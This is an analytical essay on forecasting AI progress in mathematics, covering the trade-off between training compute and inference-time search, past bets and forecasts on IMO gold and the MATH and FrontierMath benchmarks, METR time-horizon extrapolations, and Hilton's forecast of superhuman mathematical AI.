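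Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, reanalysed Jones's data and studied other techniques. They expected that for most language tasks, 10 to 100 times more compute per use could cut training compute by about a factor of ten. For tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and formal proof, they thought 100,000 to a million times more search might replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training.

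They had low confidence in that larger range because it came from extending a curve for programming problems over twice the range of the data, and because additional samples eventually stopped helping on an easier set of mathematics problems. More generally, Epoch AI estimates that the trade is useful over a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns beyond that.

MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports a more recent comparison on GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Models with about 10²⁵ operations of training compute needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while models with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. That is close to Jones's exchange rate, but the agreement may be a coincidence because these questions have little in common with Hex.

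These exchange rates lead to very different forecasts from the same large search. At Jones's rate, a thousandfold increase in search matches about 350 times the training compute. Villalobos and Atkinson suggest that, for programming, a millionfold increase in search replaces a thousandfold increase in training. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in search matches only about 30 times the training compute.

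The choice between training more and searching longer also depends on how often the model will be used. A company with millions of users saves money by training more, because each answer then costs less. For a single open problem, it makes more sense to search longer with an existing model. The best results on open problems may therefore come from runs that would be far too expensive to offer as a service.

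### Do expensive proofs predict cheap ones?

If a prover settles half of the OEIS conjectures at $5,000 each today, a later model might do it for $50 each, which would take two years if costs fell tenfold a year. The best reason to expect costs to fall is that search can produce training data. AlphaZero uses tree search to improve on its network's moves and then trains the network on the resulting games, so the network learns to find some moves without search that previously needed it. AlphaProof trains on its own proofs and disproofs in a similar way. Since Lean checks each one, a proof that took a long search is as safe to train on as one found quickly.

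A steep search curve can predict progress even if nobody trains on the proofs that large searches find. The steepness means that many problems lie just beyond the current search budget, and a model that raises every small chance of success tenfold will solve them without more search. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore suggest that evaluators use runs with large search budgets to anticipate which capabilities will later be widely available.

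The opposing view is that an expensive success shows only what a large budget can achieve now. A few hundred proofs are a small addition to a model's training data, and a proof about one family of congruences may not help with anything else. Some costs also depend little on the model's skill. If settling a conjecture requires a long computer search for a counterexample, a better model may still have to run the same search. Improving a model also may not raise its chances on every problem by the same factor.

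Whether proofs that take a lot of compute to find become training data also depends on the stage at which the search happens. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes between compute that improves a model's answers after release and compute that a laboratory uses in training. Only the second directly improves later models.

Falling costs alone can't settle the dispute. Adamczewski warns that future models may learn a conjecture's published proof and reproduce it. The cost of proving that conjecture would then drop to almost nothing, even if the models were no better at proving anything else.

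A better test would record what each conjecture costs successive models to settle, using a fixed harness and keeping the proofs private. If a model's expensive successes predict what later models will do cheaply, the conjectures it settled for $100 should usually become cheap before the ones it failed to settle. If those successes show only what heavy spending can achieve, the same conjectures should stay expensive while later models make most of their gains on others.

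Researchers could use the 38 OEIS proofs that Google DeepMind has released to measure the effect of published proofs. They could compare how much less compute a later model needs for those conjectures with how much less it needs for others that used to take about as much compute but have no public proof. If the compute needed falls sharply only for the conjectures with published proofs, the model has probably learned the proofs.

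To test whether proofs that took a lot of search compute to find make good training data, a laboratory could train one copy of a model on them and another copy on the same number of proofs that took little, with equal training compute. It would then test both copies on unrelated problems, allowing little search compute. If the copy trained on the proofs that took more search solves more problems, training on those proofs has given it skill that carries over to new problems.

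## How have earlier forecasts of AI mathematics turned out?

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI risk researchers who disagreed about how abruptly AI would advance, looked for a prediction on which they differed. They chose whether an AI would win a gold medal at the IMO in any year from 2022 to 2025. According to Christiano's post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. It happened in 2025.

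Christiano started below 4% and rose to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He didn't extrapolate from a trend because he thought there almost wasn't one. Companies had invested little in theorem proving, so they could still raise the compute by several orders of magnitude and find easy improvements. His argument about low investment was sound, and in hindsight it was a reason to forecast more than 8%.

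Yudkowsky and Christiano kept score in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Yudkowsky gained log₂(16/8), or one bit, from the gold medal. Without one, Christiano would have gained log₂(92/84), about an eighth of a bit. One bit is weak evidence about whose view of AI is better. Both men had thought gold unlikely, and a commenter who gave it a 30% chance did better than either.

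Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests, and that forecast has held up. In 2025 the hardest problem was Problem 6, which none of the gold-level systems solved. AlphaProof solved Problem 6 in 2024, but by Christiano's rule for picking the hardest problem, the hardest that year was Problem 3, which AlphaProof did not solve.

He had thought gold the more likely of the two because one of the four contests would probably have problems that were easy for a machine. A commenter who had served on the jury of another olympiad gave the example of the 2015 IMO, where a program might score 35 points without solving the hard combinatorics problem. In 2025, Google's and OpenAI's models each scored 35 points in that way. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) calls this bad luck for anyone hoping to learn from the contest, since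 the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. If the models had missed one of those five, they would have scored 28, below the gold threshold, and people might now cite the 8% as a sensible forecast.

Other forecasters did no better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong track records. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would win IMO gold by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Just before OpenAI's announcement, the price on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* implied only about a 40% chance. It had been around 85% earlier but fell during the year.

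People who followed the systems closely did better in those last weeks. On 28 June, Jiang (2025) predicted in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* that the best public language models would score 8 to 21 points and Google's internal one at least 30. The public models scored at the low end of that range, and Google's scored 35. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold. He was right to expect a medal, but general language models won it with proofs in ordinary language.

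### A bet about search

*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, written after the release of GPT-4, describes a bet with Michael Vassar. The post argues that if no AI won in time, the bottleneck was probably search algorithms rather than compute or model size. A commenter thought such a failure would instead mean that models needed to be bigger, because they could not reason well enough for the IMO even with good feedback.

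In reply, the author distinguished the quality of a model's first guess from how much the model improves by thinking longer. Existing systems wrote out one attempt from start to finish and threw it away if it failed, without trying smaller problems first or keeping partial work. The author thought fixing this would be enough to win the bet.

AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad before the bet's deadline, but the result doesn't settle the argument, because both the models and the search had improved. AlphaProof used an elaborate tree search in 2024 and missed gold by a point. OpenAI credited its 2025 result to new reinforcement learning methods and more compute at test time. Seed-Prover 1.5, which saves the lemmas it proves, solved the same five problems as OpenAI's model but took longer. The bet would have been more informative if it had fixed either the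 model or the search method.

### The MATH benchmark

People also made many numerical forecasts about MATH, which tests final answers rather than proofs. These are easier to check than a yes-or-no bet.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced the MATH benchmark in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. The best model at the time scored 6.9%, and they calculated that, on a log-linear trend, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. Extrapolating from the results for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives the same figure. Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters raised its score from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, the remaining 33 points would take another 26 tenfold increases, which gives 1.5 × 10⁹ × 10²⁶, or roughly 10³⁵ parameters.

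In June 2022, Google's Minerva scored 50.3% with 540 billion parameters. Extrapolating from the GPT-2 results gives about 10% for a model of that size. Google had trained Minerva on mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took a majority vote over many answers. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that having models write out a solution before answering lowered their scores. They also said that large gains would need new algorithms, so their estimate of 10³⁵ parameters was a fair description of the old method, but it was no use for predicting when someone would reach 40%.

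Jacob Steinhardt, one of the paper's authors, commissioned forecasts in August 2021 from Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions.

| Date | Median forecast, August 2021 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2025 | 52% | 94.8% (by January 2025) |

Steinhardt had found the 52% forecast for 2025 surprisingly high. Minerva nearly reached that score three years early, on the day the first forecast, of 12.7%, came due. The previous record was about 7%, so the first forecast would have been too high if the question had closed a day earlier.

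Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record. Its forecast for 2026 gave about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% on the MATH dataset. Steinhardt's PhD student Alexander Wei predicted 30% by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. By January 2025 the best score was 94.8%, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). In July 2025, Wei announced OpenAI's gold-level result at the IMO.

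Other people bet money against fast progress. In 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, that no more than one of several milestones would happen before 2026. One milestone was a score above 90% on MATH (*Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*). Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023.

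### Forecasts that were too high

Forecasts for MATH made after Minerva were much closer, and some were too high. The June 2023 result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's July 2022 forecast, so he had slightly overestimated progress (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting*). The median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3%, and the result fell below the lower quartile of 70.7%.

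As well as extending a trend, Steinhardt listed possible improvements, such as better prompts and more mathematical training data, and estimated how many points each would add. Most of these improvements happened. He forgot that larger models usually train on more data of every kind, and that a new record-holder can be worse than the old one in some respects. The 2023 record, for example, came from a version of GPT-4 with far less specialized mathematical training than Minerva.

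In a survey about AI progress in 2025, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score was 40% and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best reported score from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts from before o3 were far too low and later ones were somewhat too high, so some of the median's accuracy may be luck.

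The Epoch AI reviewer had expected a score clearly above 50%, and had considered even 75% reasonable. The 75% figure depended on models solving nearly all the problems rated undergraduate or graduate level, but those ratings turned out to be a poor guide to what AI could solve. The reviewer also blames the high forecast on reading too much into o3's jump to 25%, a score OpenAI had measured itself. In Epoch AI's own tests, o3's highest score was 18.7%.

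Forecasters underestimated one jump in performance, and some of them then expected another too soon. This sample is too small to conclude that forecasts made after a breakthrough are usually too high.

### Could time horizons have predicted the gold medal?

After the 2025 IMO, a commenter in an online discussion claimed that OpenAI's result had been predictable from the work of METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes 80% of the time.

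The commenter put o3's 80% horizon at 20 minutes. OpenAI had released o3 three months before the contest, and the commenter assumed that a company's internal models are six months ahead of its public ones, giving nine months of progress. With a doubling every three months, the horizon would have grown to 160 minutes. IMO contestants have 90 minutes per problem on average, and gold required 35 of 42 points, or 83%, so the commenter considered a gold medal "not unlikely".

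The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Months of progress after o3 | Doubling time | Predicted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 months | 160 minutes |
| 9 | 4 months | 95 minutes |
| 9 | 6 months | 57 minutes |
| 3 | 3 months | 40 minutes |
| 3 | 4 months | 34 minutes |

Without the six-month lead, for which the commenter gave no source, the prediction falls well short of 90 minutes. The commenter also shortened the doubling time to three months, from about four for machine learning tasks, reasoning that mathematical answers are easier to check. This adjustment has some support from the METR findings the commenter cited, which show that horizons in mathematics are longer and double faster. The match between 80% reliability and 83% of the points is looser, because the gold-level models all solved the same five problems and failed the same one, rather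 than having an 80% chance on each.

Another commenter applied the same method to a math competition score and got the opposite answer. Google's Deep Think had scored about 50% on the USAMO in May 2025. On METR's software tasks, the 50% horizon is about four times as long as the 80% horizon, so going from 50% to 80% on problems of the same length takes two doublings. At three months per doubling, that would take six months, but the IMO was two months away.

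All these calculations date from after the contest. The first commenter claimed to have predicted the gold in advance from METR's research, but gave no date or probability. When asked about OSWorld, a test of computer use on which the best score was then 45%, the commenter replied that the trend suggested more than 80% by the end of 2025, depending on when companies released new models. Epoch AI gives the final result as 72.6%. The forecast was too high, although OSWorld is not a mathematics benchmark and its maintainers changed most of its tasks during the year. The method's match with the IMO result, which was worked out afterwards, is therefore only weak evidence that the method works. The commenter also used it to suggest that AI could reach the level of AI researchers by early 2027, a date that has not yet arrived.

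### Why so many forecasts were too low

Hypermind's forecasters, Samotsvety and Wei all forecast too low on MATH because they failed to foresee one paper, Minerva, so their errors are not independent. Similarly, one year's results decided every bet on the IMO. The record therefore contains about two large surprises, even though dozens of people were wrong about each.

Forecasters in 2021 also had very little data, only scores for a few versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, all close to zero. From these they could estimate how scores rose with model size, but not how much a new method could raise them. A commenter on Steinhardt's first review suggested looking at progress on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. One such case would not justify forecasting a score of 50% on MATH, but it would justify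 giving that score more than a tiny probability.

Some errors came from overlooking recent results. Steinhardt notes that in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the superforecasters' early forecasts of 2024 accuracy on the MATH benchmark had a 95th percentile of only 55%. They had not accounted for Minerva, which had already reached 50%. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament.

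Low effort doesn't fully explain why the forecasts were too low. Hypermind's prizes came to about $20 per participant for each question, and its website limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. But Samotsvety's forecasters were well paid and had no such limits, and their forecasts were also too low.

The tournament's participants were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen and about how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, so a general bias against new technology doesn't explain their AI forecasts either.

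Trend lines forecast well while the method stays the same, but in AI mathematics the method has changed every year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters failed to beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend across the 38 tournament questions with known answers, but many of those questions concerned quantities that change slowly. For MATH in 2021, extending the trend in model size would have given the worst forecast of all.

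### Forecasts that are still open

Most past forecasts concerned contests and benchmarks, and it was unclear how much success on them would mean for research. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent Lean user, doubted in July 2025 that a machine with IMO skills would help researchers. He had arrived at Cambridge as a student with an IMO gold medal and been of no use to the research mathematicians there. He thought it was a big open question whether AI would get from school techniques to modern research ideas. Since then, provers have had some success in research, settling many minor conjectures and a few of the Erdős problems that Bloom picked for their difficulty.

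The most detailed forecast for research mathematics, Hilton's *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, also dates from the second half of 2025. Hilton considers vastly superhuman mathematical AI a serious possibility within four to eight years, or by about 2029 to 2033. He defines it as a system that, given a problem for which a human mathematician could find an informal proof in about ten years, returns a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours. He leaves out AI speeding up its own development, which could bring the date forward, as well as catastrophes and a coordinated slowdown.

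Hilton's main reason is that a computer can check the answers. Researchers reached superhuman play with fairly little effort in board games and video games, where scoring is automatic and takes little compute. He thinks mathematics needs two more things, both achievable. One is a way to generate varied problems of steadily rising difficulty, since problems written by people will run out. The other is reliable translation from ordinary mathematical language into formal statements.

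Most jobs lack such a check. An AI that manages a business may have to wait months to find out whether a decision was good, and companies would need years to collect enough of this feedback. Hilton therefore expects several years in which AI far surpasses mathematicians but still does worse than people at most office jobs.

Hilton supports this with AI companies' revenue, which he put at about 0.01% of world GDP. Growing tenfold every four years, it would reach only about 1% by 2033. This part of the argument already looks weak, because that rate is about 1.8-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew about 4.8-fold in 2025. One year of fast growth doesn't establish a trend, but broad automation could follow mathematics sooner than Hilton's figures imply.

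Replies to Hilton challenged the gap on other grounds. One commenter doubted that the 2025 IMO results relied on formal proof. If companies had instead taught models to check informal arguments reliably, the commenter argued, the same skill might carry over to software and AI research, and those fields would not lag far behind mathematics. Hilton agreed that formal proof had probably not driven the recent results, but he expected it to matter more later, when there are no human answers to check against. Another commenter argued that mathematicians are held back less by proofs than by a lack of ideas about what to prove, and that a proof checker cannot supply those ideas.

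Some people expected much faster progress. One commenter offered to bet that there would be superhuman AI mathematicians by the end of 2026, giving this a probability of at least 50%. That deadline is less than three months away, and the bet would be hard to judge without a definition of "superhuman". AI already matches the best students at the IMO, but the best model tested on Bloom's 68 problems has settled five.

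Another reply quotes a February 2025 scenario by the blogger L Rudolf L. In it, AI easily wins IMO gold, and Google DeepMind uses a huge amount of compute to search proof trees and solves a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar reward each. AI did win gold that July. The scenario dates the Millennium Prize solution to 2025 or 2026, and has scientists handing the mathematical part of almost any project to AI by 2027.

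Hilton's forecast will be hard to score even in 2033, because if a system fails on an open problem, mathematicians may not have been able to solve it in ten years either. A fairer test would give a model the statements, without proofs, of theorems that mathematicians proved after its training ended, and count how many it can prove in Lean in two hours each.
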